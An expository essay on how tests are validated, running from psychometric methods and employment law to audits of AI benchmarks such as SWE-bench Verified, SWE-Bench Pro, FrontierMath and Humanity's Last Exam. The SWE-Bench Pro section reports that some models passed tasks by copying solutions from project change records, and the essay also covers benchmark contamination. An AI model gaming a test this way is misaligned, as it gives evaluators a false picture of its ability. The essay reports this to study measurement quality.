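In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more demanding use of correlations. Two tests may correlate because they measure the same ability or because they have the same format. To separate these explanations, researchers measure at least two abilities by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, which Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

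Suppose the authors of the reasoning test measure both reasoning and vocabulary, each with a timed written test and with an untimed interview. Here are some invented results, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Reasoning, written | Vocabulary, written | Reasoning, interview | Vocabulary, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written | (0.85) | | | |
| Vocabulary, written | 0.55 | (0.88) | | |
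| Reasoning, interview | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Vocabulary, interview | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.82) |

Two measures of the same ability should correlate well even when their methods differ. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of the other ability, including those that use the same method. The vocabulary measures pass because they correlate at 0.65, the highest correlation in the table. The reasoning measures fail because the written reasoning test correlates at 0.35 with the reasoning interview but at 0.55 with the written vocabulary test. Perhaps both written tests depend on reading speed.

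Rossiter complained that this procedure never involves examining the construct. He was right that the table does not show what any of the four measures is about. If we replaced "reasoning" with "patience" in every heading, the numbers would stay the same.

But the authors claim that their written test measures reasoning regardless of format. If the written test and the interview both measured reasoning well, their scores would correlate more than 0.35, so at least one of them does not. Showing that the items match the authors' definition would not make this claim true. Their table does not show which measure is inadequate, so they would need a third method to find out, such as asking people to find mistakes in real arguments.

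### In defence of latent variables

The authors might hope to blame noise for the low correlation between their two reasoning measures. Statisticians can estimate what it would be without random error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.35 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.42

The correlation is still low after correcting for noise, so noise is not the main problem. Latent variable models correct for noise in many measures at once, which is one reason to keep using them despite their failures.

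*Attack on the Pseudometricians*, an essay defending latent variable models, gives the example of researchers asking both partners in a couple, separately, how often they had sex in the past month. The partners' answers typically correlate at only about 0.6, although the true number is the same for both, so at least some answers must be wrong. It therefore makes sense to treat the true number as an unobserved variable that influences both answers. Even a correlation of 1 would not prove the answers right, because both partners might have the same reason to lie. The essay compares latent variables to radiation, which people cannot sense but can detect with a Geiger counter.

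The essay is more cautious about broad traits such as extraversion. It says that a statistical analysis can show that a questionnaire is a poor measure but cannot establish whether such a trait exists, because that requires knowledge of personality. This is a sensible limit on what the models can do, and it applies to reasoning too. Researchers can, however, test the name they have given a factor. In 1995 Ed Diener and colleagues found that two broad factors explained most of the correlations among six emotions, and called them positive and negative affect. Payne and Schimmack later repeated the study with additional items about how pleasant or unpleasant people felt, and found that these matched the factors. Similarly, if the reasoning test's developers believe that their factor is the ability to find rules, they could design a task that requires little else and see how closely scores on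 it correlate with the factor.

### The same items in different groups

Correlations within each group may not reveal that a test is biased against one of them. Suppose complicated wording lowers the score of everyone still learning English by exactly three points on the reasoning test. Subtracting the same number from every learner's score doesn't change the correlations among learners, so the test would look equally good among learners and fluent speakers. But a learner would score three points lower than a fluent speaker who reasoned equally well.

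Researchers therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that the items work in the same way in different groups. They add a constant to the reflective model's equation:

x_i = τ_i + λ_i·η + ε_i

The constant τ_i (tau) is the expected score on item i for someone whose ability is at the zero point of the scale. If the loading λ_i differs between groups, the score on item i depends more strongly on the ability in one group than in the other. If only the constant differs, the item is easier for one group than for equally able people in the other. Average scores can be compared fairly only if both are the same across groups. For items with right and wrong answers, people of equal ability should have the same chance of answering correctly in either group.

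To check one syllogism, researchers could take people who got about 25 of the other 39 items right. If 70% of the fluent speakers in this group solve the syllogism but only 45% of the learners do, something about the item puts learners at a disadvantage. A judge might then notice that it contains a double negative, which nobody had objected to before. Her judgement would explain the result, but she might never have looked for the problem without the scores.

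The check would miss wording that made every item harder for learners by the same amount. Researchers would be matching learners with fluent speakers who reason less well, so no single item would stand out. To detect this, they would need other evidence, such as how much learners improve when they take the test in their first language. Invariance also does not show what a test measures, since people in two groups might misunderstand an item in the same way.

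Comparing Ana's 31 points with the language model's 36 also depends on invariance. If large numbers, such as those in the series that adds 427, hindered people but not language models, a person and a model with the same score on the number series might not be equally good at finding rules.

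## How far does expert judgement carry tests of human ability?

Rossiter wrote mostly about questionnaires, but Robert Ebel, a specialist in educational testing, had defended a similar view for tests of ability decades earlier. In *Must All Tests Be Valid?*, Ebel (1961) called validity "one of the major deities in the pantheon of the psychometrician" and complained that testers praised it a great deal but did little about it.

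Ebel mainly objected to checking tests against an outside criterion, such as teachers' ratings. The ratings have to be checked against something else, and so on, so at some point testers have to accept a measure because of what it consists of. In an extract that a newsletter reprinted as *Validity by Numbers vs. Validity by Theory* (1999), Ebel warned that testers would end up using "the loudness of the thunder as a criterion" for the voltage of the lightning.

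In 1961 he wanted testers to ask instead whether scores were meaningful. To judge that, they needed an exact account of how they had produced the scores, but also statistical evidence of reliability, norms, and some knowledge of how the scores related to other measures. In a 1983 article on ability tests, he put more weight on a written rationale that defined the ability, described the tasks and explained why those tasks were a good way to measure it.

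His view works very well for some tests. Suppose a teacher wants to know how much of this year's 500-word spelling list Ana's nephew has learned. She draws 40 words at random and reads them aloud, and he spells 31 correctly. He can probably spell about 78% of the list, give or take 12 percentage points. The teacher needs no theory of spelling to conclude this, because the list defines the ability and random sampling lets her generalise from 40 words to 500.

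This argument does not work for the 40-item reasoning test, because nobody has a list of all reasoning problems to draw from. The test developers could still write Ebel's rationale, but to explain why number series measure reasoning well, they would have to make a claim about how people solve them, which could be wrong.

In 2007 Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen revived the emphasis on content in *Educational Researcher*. They thought the prevailing theory of construct validity gave test developers little practical help, so they proposed dividing the evaluation of a test into two parts. The internal part would cover the test's content, its reliability and the mental processes it requires. The external part would cover its place in a nomological network, its usefulness and its effects on people. The internal part would determine what the test measures. A school system could then defend its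 algebra test mainly by showing that it had carefully defined algebra and written items to match that definition, whether or not the scores predicted anything.

Their position is more moderate than Rossiter's, since nobody can study reliability or mental processes until people take the test.

### Items and answers

Samuel Messick objected to relying on content because people draw conclusions from scores, which depend on how test-takers respond as well as on what the test contains. Suppose two classes take the same algebra test, but one has practised on a stolen copy. A high score is evidence of skill in algebra only in the class that had not seen the questions.

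Messick also noticed that a test's content supports conclusions from good performance better than conclusions from bad performance. If Ana's nephew spells "necessary" correctly, he can spell it, but if he gets it wrong, he may have misheard the teacher or been too nervous to think. So even the spelling test needs evidence beyond its word list to show which words he cannot spell.

The industrial psychologist Robert Guion, in a 1977 article about his "discontent" with content validity, agreed that it was not really a kind of validity. But he thought an employer could justify a test by its content if it met several conditions. The test must sample behaviour whose meaning people generally accept. The employer must define that behaviour unambiguously and show that it is relevant to the purpose. Qualified judges must agree that the test samples it adequately, and scorers must be able to observe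 and mark the answers reliably. The spelling test meets all the conditions. The reasoning test does not clearly meet the first, because we only see Ana pick answers, and people can disagree about whether that amounts to reasoning.

Several specialists replied to Lissitz and Samuelsen in the same journal. Susan Embretson doubted that the proposal could rely so heavily on experts' classifications of items, since items in one category may call for different skills. Joanna Gorin also wanted evidence about how people arrive at their answers. Stephen Sireci agreed that content deserved more attention but insisted that testers must validate a test for the purpose it serves.

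The item "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" illustrates Embretson's point. Any mathematics teacher would classify it as algebra, but if it offers the answers 3, 4, 5 and 6, a pupil who knows no algebra can try each number until one works. Lissitz and Samuelsen include mental processes in their internal part, so a careful developer would catch this problem. But she would do so by finding out what pupils do, which weakens the claim that content should be at the centre.

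The argument over purposes has lasted longer. Shepard (2016) holds that a test's intended purpose always shapes its design, so researchers should organise validation around particular uses. She answers the complaint that this makes validity too broad to be practical by saying that Kane's approach helps researchers set priorities. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, observes that there is still no definition that everyone in the debate accepts.

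### Counting the experts' votes

Test developers who rely on experts usually report how far the experts agree. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed asking each expert whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for doing a job well. The content validity ratio is then

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n_e is how many of them call the item essential. It is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do, and negative if fewer than half do. If seven of eight experts call a syllogism essential, the ratio is (7 − 4)/4, or 0.75.

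Lawshe set the minimum by asking how much agreement could easily arise by chance. If eight experts tossed coins, seven or more would say "essential" only 3.5% of the time, so seven votes, a ratio of 0.75, are enough. Six votes are not, because coin tosses would produce six or more 14% of the time. The minimum is much lower with 40 experts, where an item passes with 26 votes, a ratio of 0.30, even though 14 experts do not consider it essential. Passing shows only that the experts agreed more than chance would easily explain, which is a low standard for experts.

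Nursing and health researchers more often use the content validity index. Experts rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or 4. If seven of eight experts do, the index is 0.88. A common rule requires an index of 1.00 with five or fewer experts and at least 0.78 with six or more. For a whole test, researchers can average the item indexes, usually aiming for at least 0.90, or calculate the share of items that every expert rated 3 or 4, where 0.80 is a usual minimum. These two methods can give different verdicts. Suppose one of eight experts rates 20 items on the reasoning test below 3, and every other rating is a 3 or 4. If the test has 40 items, the average is 0.94, which passes, but the share of items approved by all eight experts is 0.50, which fails.

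Neither number shows whether the experts share a mistake. If all eight overlook that many adults recognise 1, 4, 9, 16 as the square numbers, the item can still get an index of 1.

The numbers also depend on who is on the panel. Seven of eight psychologists who study everyday decisions might call an item about weighing uncertain evidence essential, for a ratio of 0.75. If only two of eight logicians did, the ratio would be −0.5. The two panels define reasoning differently, but readers can't see this if developers report the ratio without the definition.

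The most serious omission is that experts rate only the items they are given, so a test of 40 number series could get a perfect index as a test of reasoning without including a single syllogism. Developers can avoid this by asking experts what is missing before asking them about relevance. Some designers of medical questionnaires also ask patients, who may know about symptoms that no professional thought to include. But the usual indices don't reflect whether developers asked. Rossiter's C-OAR-SE procedure is stricter about coverage than these indices, although it neglects scores.

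### Sorting the items of 112 scales

Researchers can treat judgements about content as data and study how well people make them. In 1991 James Anderson and David Gerbing gave students a set of items and the definitions of several constructs, and asked them to match each item to the definition it fitted best. They wanted to find out cheaply which items would later load on the wrong factor. They preferred ordinary people to experts because they thought judges should resemble the people who will answer the questionnaire.

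Suppose 20 judges sort an analogy, and 15 put it under "reasoning", four under "vocabulary" and one under "memory". Anderson and Gerbing's first statistic is the share who sort the item correctly:

p_sa = n_c / N = 15/20 = 0.75

Their second statistic subtracts the most popular wrong answer:

c_sv = (n_c − n_o) / N = (15 − 4)/20 = 0.55

The second number is lower because four judges thought the analogy was about vocabulary, which the authors of the test would want to know.

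Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, in *Content Validation Guidelines* (2019), used this method on a large scale. They collected all 112 new scales that four journals of management and applied psychology had published between 2010 and 2016, and recruited 6,240 people on Mechanical Turk to judge them. Some judges sorted items in Anderson and Gerbing's way, while others used a 1999 method and rated how well each item matched a definition. The researchers made the task harder by also giving judges the definitions of two related constructs. For a scale of "citizenship fatigue", these were role overload and subjective stress, and an item about feeling worn out could plausibly belong to any of the three.

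The results let researchers compare a new scale with those that journals have recently accepted, which is more informative than comparing it with chance. Such a comparison was overdue. Colquitt and colleagues searched the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and found 9,540 hits for "reliability" but only 60 for "content validation".

The study also shows that large numbers of untrained people can do part of what Rossiter asked of a "verbally intelligent" expert. But its standard is relative, so if most published scales matched their definitions badly, a scale could do better than most and still be poor. Colquitt and colleagues point out that neither method detects missing content. They also limited the study to rating scales for attitudes, beliefs, traits and behaviour. To assess a statement such as "I feel worn out by helping colleagues", a judge mostly needs to understand the words, but to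 assess a number series she would also have to know how people find the answer.

### When experts decide the right answers

Experts have even more influence over the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. The test is based on a definition of emotional intelligence as a set of abilities: perceiving emotions, using them in thinking, understanding them and managing them. The second version, from 2002, has 141 items. In one task, people look at a photograph of a face and rate how strongly it expresses sadness, fear and other emotions. In another, they read about someone in a difficult situation and rate how well various actions would help.

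If the rule is the obvious one, 30 follows 2, 6, 12, 20 regardless of what anyone thinks, but nobody can calculate how much sadness there is in a face. The MSCEIT therefore offers two scoring methods, both based on agreement. In general consensus scoring, a person's points for an answer equal the share of a large sample who gave the same answer. If 60% of the sample rated a face 4 out of 5 for sadness, everyone who answers 4 gets 0.60 points. Expert scoring uses the shares from a panel of experts instead.

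In 2003 John Mayer, Peter Salovey, David Caruso and Gill Sitarenios compared scoring a test of emotional intelligence by experts' answers with scoring it by the general public's. Their experts were 21 members of a society for research on emotions, and their general sample was 2,112 people. The share of experts who chose each answer correlated at 0.91 with the share of the general sample who chose it, and people's scores under the two methods correlated above 0.95. The experts also agreed with one another more than ordinary people did, especially about faces, which psychologists have studied closely. If expertise in emotions is real, experts should agree most where the research is clearest, so this pattern is the best evidence in the study that the panel had real expertise.

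The correlation above 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because both methods score an answer by its popularity and the same answers were popular in both groups. Two nearly identical answer keys will produce nearly identical scores, whether the keys are right or wrong.

Consensus and expert scoring had not always given the same results. The MSCEIT's predecessor, the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale, used two of its own authors as the experts. In 2001 Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews reported giving it to 704 people, along with tests of cognitive ability and personality. The scores correlated moderately with cognitive ability and hardly at all with personality, as one would hope for an ability. But women did better on average when the key came from the general consensus and men did better when it came from the experts, so any conclusion about which sex had more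 emotional intelligence depended on the choice of key.

Two people are a very small panel, so their personal quirks could explain much of the disagreement. A panel of 21 averages out such quirks, but not a mistake that most of its members make, and the public may well make the same mistake.

Syllogisms show how this could happen. Suppose all nurses are employees and some employees are tired. It doesn't follow that some nurses are tired, because the tired employees might all be porters. If 70% of people said it did follow, because the conclusion sounds likely, consensus scoring would give them 0.70 points and Ana, who saw the mistake, 0.30. We can tell that this key is wrong because logic gives us the answer independently of the vote, but the MSCEIT has no such check for the sad face.

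Consensus scoring also rules out very hard items. If only one person in ten can see that a smile is forced, the other nine will score higher. Such a test could identify people who misread ordinary expressions, but not people who read faces better than nearly everyone else, and an intelligence test ought to identify both.

Using the public's answers as the key is justified for some items, because what an expression means is partly a matter of convention, as it is with words. Someone who sees anger in a face that everyone else finds friendly will get along badly with people, so in that case the majority's reading is the one worth knowing. But using this key changes the claim, because the score now measures how well a person knows what others would say. That knowledge may be useful, but it is not the same as detecting what the person in the photograph felt.

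Researchers have also tried setting the answer key without a vote. They can ask the person in the photograph what he was feeling, or they can take the answers from a theory of which situations produce which emotions, as MacCann and Roberts did for a test they published in 2008. The person may misreport his feelings and the theory may be false, but researchers can investigate both possibilities, whereas they can check a vote only against more votes.

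Emotional intelligence may still exist. The moderate correlation between test scores and cognitive ability is some evidence that it does, and agreement between experts and the public makes it less likely that the answer key was written carelessly. But choosing a key means deciding what counts as success. To say that Ana scores higher because she perceives emotions better, researchers must show that she is right about what people feel.

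### Job samples and inferred traits in American law

American employers have had a legal reason to distinguish tests that experts can approve by examining their content from tests that need other evidence. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which EEOC's *Questions & Answers* date to 25 August 1978, apply when a hiring process has an "adverse impact" on a group defined by race, sex or ethnicity. A common rule of thumb is that a process has adverse impact if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths, so the firm has to justify the tests responsible.

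The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allows an employer to defend a test by its content when the test is a representative sample of the job. Suppose the law firm that wants to hire Ana gives every applicant a lease with ten mistakes in it, lets them use the same reference books as its staff, and counts the mistakes they find. To defend this test, the firm would need a job analysis showing that checking contracts is an important part of the job and that the lease and working conditions are realistic. It would not need to show that scores correlate with later performance.

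The 40-item reasoning test falls under a different rule. An employer cannot rely "solely or primarily" on content for a test that involves inferences about mental processes. The Guidelines list intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgement, leadership and spatial ability as examples. Calling reasoning a "skill" would not solve the firm's problem, because it would then have to define the skill by observable aspects of the work and use a test that closely resembles that work. Its test does not, since nobody at the firm completes number series for clients.

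The firm could still try to defend the test through construct validity. It would have to name and define the construct, and show empirically that the test measures it and that the construct is related to important parts of the job. The regulation describes this as an "extensive and arduous effort", and it normally includes at least one study of whether scores are related to job performance.

Even the lease test supports only some decisions. Before ranking the applicants who reach a minimum score, the firm must show that those with higher scores are likely to do better work. Someone who finds nine mistakes may be no better at the job than someone who finds eight, if the extra mistake is a misplaced comma.

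The Guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that their validation requirement is unlawful, because it puts a heavier burden on employers than the Civil Rights Act does and pushes them towards hiring by race to avoid lawsuits. The Office counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. In its view, aptitude tests are presumptively related to the job, and an employer need only show that a test is a reasonable way to pursue a valid interest.

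OPM (2026), the agency in charge of federal personnel rules, then removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring methods be job-related and rest on sound job analysis. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a rule for review on 16 October. The rule would withdraw the parts on validation. The Commission projected in its agenda that it would complete the rule in November and that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Until then, the Commission's version of the Guidelines still applies to private employers. Even if the rule takes effect, the Civil Rights Act would still require employers to show that a test with a disparate impact is job-related.

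The Office of Legal Counsel's argument is about how much proof the government may demand from employers. A legal presumption that aptitude tests are job-related would relieve the law firm of a burden of proof, but the firm would know no more about whether the 40 items measure reasoning or whether people who do well on them are good at checking contracts.

### Tasks and capacities

The old rule about content is sensible for testers to follow, whatever happens to it in law, but it sorts tests by type, and a single test can support claims of both kinds. If Ana finds eight of the ten mistakes, the firm can conclude that she is fairly good at finding mistakes in leases like this one. For that, it needs only experts to establish that the lease is typical and the mistakes are real, and enough leases to rule out luck. If the firm concludes that she has good judgement and can be trusted with a merger,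 it is claiming that she has an ability that carries over to unfamiliar work, and the lawyers who approved the lease have no special knowledge of whether she does.

People often cross this line without noticing when they interpret school tests. Teachers can judge whether an algebra test covers the year's syllabus, and a pupil who solves most of a fair sample of its problems can do most of the syllabus. But her report may say that she "understands algebra". To check this, her teacher could give her a problem of a kind the class has never practised, or ask her to explain why a method works. The teacher cannot predict from the syllabus how she will do on either task.

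## Do AI benchmarks that experts approved measure what they say?

People who build AI benchmarks face the algebra teacher's problem. They can choose sensible tasks and write correct answers, but readers will take a high score to mean that a model "can program" or "understands mathematics". In 2025 and 2026, auditors rechecked four prominent benchmarks that experts had written, screened or recommended, and found serious faults in all of them. Some answer keys contained errors, so models lost points for correct answers. Some items did not match what the benchmark was supposed to test. Models also sometimes scored well without using the ability that readers had in mind.

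### What the authors of benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues studied how researchers support the claims they make for their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and a language model. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard papers that were off topic, such as those that dealt only with energy use. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one expert answered a list of questions and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

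| What the experts recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| The authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among benchmarks that have one) | 47.8% |
| The authors offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| They compare the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| They compare models with people | 32.4% |
| They use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

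Many authors also used convenience sampling, meaning they chose items that were easy to get. In 12.3% of cases, this was the only sampling method they used. The review is inconsistent about how many used it at least in part, so the total could be 27% or 39%.

The figure for evidence of validity reflects a lenient standard. The experts counted a paper if, for example, its authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. So about half the authors addressed validity, and presumably fewer addressed it well. A contested definition, however, is not necessarily a fault. People disagree about what makes a model "harmless", but a researcher who says which meaning she has chosen has done what Rossiter asked.

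The review also relies on expert judgement. Two experts independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Other experts might well have called more or fewer definitions contested. Bean and colleagues coded what authors wrote and did not test whether better-rated benchmarks predict more about what models can do.

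They make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers can follow four of them largely by thinking and reading:

- define the phenomenon
- choose items that represent it
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- justify the benchmark's validity

The other four require them to look at what models do:

- check whether unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, affect the scores
- look for signs that models have seen the items before
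- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse the mistakes that models make

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, and use both kinds of evidence. From its description, they conclude that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics but that its authors should say more about how this relates to general logical reasoning. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. This suggests that some models had seen the originals in training, which nobody could have learned by reading the problems.

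### How developers screened SWE-bench

The review covers only conference papers, so it can miss benchmarks that companies release on their own. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well models program.

It comes from SWE-bench, a larger collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, usually a user's complaint, and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. The project's own programmers wrote these tests to check their own solution, without other people's solutions in mind.

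Marking can be unfair when a test requires details that the model was not given. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a user who noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass, a model had to make the program display a warning in the exact words that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI therefore worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers judged each problem separately, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They objected to 38.3% of the problems because the description was too vague and to 61.1% because the tests might fail correct solutions. In all, they rejected 68.3%, and OpenAI chose the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

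GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 16% of the problems in the original set and 33.2% in the new one. Models also did better within each level of difficulty, so the gain did not come only from removing hard problems. Trained experts reviewed the problems carefully and knew which faults to look for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed, mainly because three people had examined each one.

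### What the 2026 audit found

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

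They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name. A correct solution that used any other name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not mention. One such item came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only the third. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The benchmark is supposed to show whether a model can solve the problem it has been given, so this item did not match the definition.

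OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, so Epoch AI's estimate was too low even if the other 362 had no faults.

Three careful developers could miss such faults because seeing the key's answer makes it harder to think of others. Suppose the reasoning test contains the series 2, 4, 8, and the key gives 16 as the next number. A judge who knows the key will see that each number is double the one before, but she may not notice that someone could add 2, then 4, then 6, and answer 14. To find out whether the key is fair, she has to think of every good answer people might give. A model's failed attempts give her other answers to consider.

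### Problems the models had already seen

OpenAI's other finding concerned contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training text. The company had warned of this in 2024 because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

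OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about every problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or word-for-word details of the description. Google's model produced both for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI checked that it had not revealed them to the models in the strongest cases.

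This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

Contamination undermines the inference from score to ability even when the item and its key are perfect. A model can lose points when unfair tests reject its correct solutions to some problems and gain points when contamination lets it remember solutions to others, so the 80.9% may overstate or understate how well it fixes bugs.

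A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes it information. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and another model's by up to 15. Both differences are larger than the six points the best score had gained in half a year. A small lead on this benchmark may therefore be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

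### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* said the benchmark would give "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities".

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

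Some of the faults were the same as before, such as tests that required particular details. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

The best score had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model with the best score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that checked too little could account for about 69 of these. For each of the other 36 or more, either the model guessed what the tests required, it already had the answer, or the fault did not make the task impossible to pass.

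The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Passing a task this way shows only that the model can find the answer in those records, even though an engineer might call the task entirely fair.

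### Exams that experts wrote themselves

SWE-bench takes its tasks from software projects, whose programmers did not intend them as test questions. Two other benchmarks also turned out to have many errors, even though experts wrote their questions specifically for testing.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of new problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Other mathematicians checked every problem for mistakes and ambiguity, and made sure a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

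In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers followed this up, Epoch AI released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The difficulty of the mathematics does not seem to explain the errors, since the error rate was 38% in the hardest tier and 43% in the rest.

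The reviewers in 2024 had therefore missed a great deal, unless the problems that mathematicians added later were much worse. The errors were in the answer key or the wording of the problems, and nobody doubts that the problems are about advanced mathematics. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, says that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The original scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do.

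The other benchmark has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes it as the final academic benchmark of its kind, and the University of Sydney (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed. One question asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription, and another is about hummingbird tendons.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's developers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

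Part of the problem was that the experts who reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos also blames the developers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong.

This rule favours questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have a wrong key, and models solve 80% of the 900 sound ones. Only 180 sound questions survive. Nearly all of the 100 bad ones survive too, because a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the key. The share of bad questions has risen from 10% to 36%. In general, if e is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and s is the share of sound questions that models solve, then

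share of wrong keys among the questions models fail = e / (e + (1 − e)·(1 − s))

The share of failures caused by errors in the answer key grows as models improve. If models solved 98% of the sound questions, these errors would account for 85% of their failures. So a benchmark with a modest number of errors can work well while models are weak and become misleading as they get better. For the same reason, the problems that a strong model keeps failing are a good place to look for mistakes.

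### How the faults came to light

Rossiter held that scores are irrelevant to whether a measure is valid, so he would have excluded some of the most useful evidence in these audits. OpenAI chose 138 problems to review because a model kept failing them. Its filter for SWE-Bench Pro examined models' attempts, and an unlikely run of successes led OpenAI to the contamination. For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, AI helped by reviewing the questions and answers, which is closer to what Rossiter's judges do.

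But a failed attempt cannot show what, if anything, is wrong with an item, since the item may just be hard. Someone had to read the description and the tests to see that the tests required a function name the description didn't mention. Rossiter could therefore say that the scores only suggested a problem, and that the engineers judged the items by comparing them with what they were supposed to test. This defence is fair when the answer key is wrong or the item doesn't match the definition.

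Expert review does not detect contamination. A programming problem reads the same whether or not a model has memorised the solution, so it can be a fair test for one model and worthless for another. The same problem arises in Messick's example of a class that practised on a stolen copy of its algebra test. We have to study the models' answers to tell the difference.

### In defence of expert review

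An audit that starts with the tasks that models fail will not find tests that are too easy to pass, because models do well on them. The engineers who read the SWE-Bench Pro tasks found more than twice as many of these tests as the AI agents did, although they too saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Developers who want to find all such tests also need people to read the tasks that models pass.

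Reading a benchmark is also the best way to find out what it leaves out. The developers who screened SWE-bench estimated that, of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 196 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. All 500 are in Python, and none asks anyone to plan a new program or find out what a customer needs. A programmer can see from this that the benchmark covers a small part of software engineering. Correlations between scores on the 500 problems could not reveal this, because they contain no information about omitted tasks, and the usual content validity indices could miss it too.

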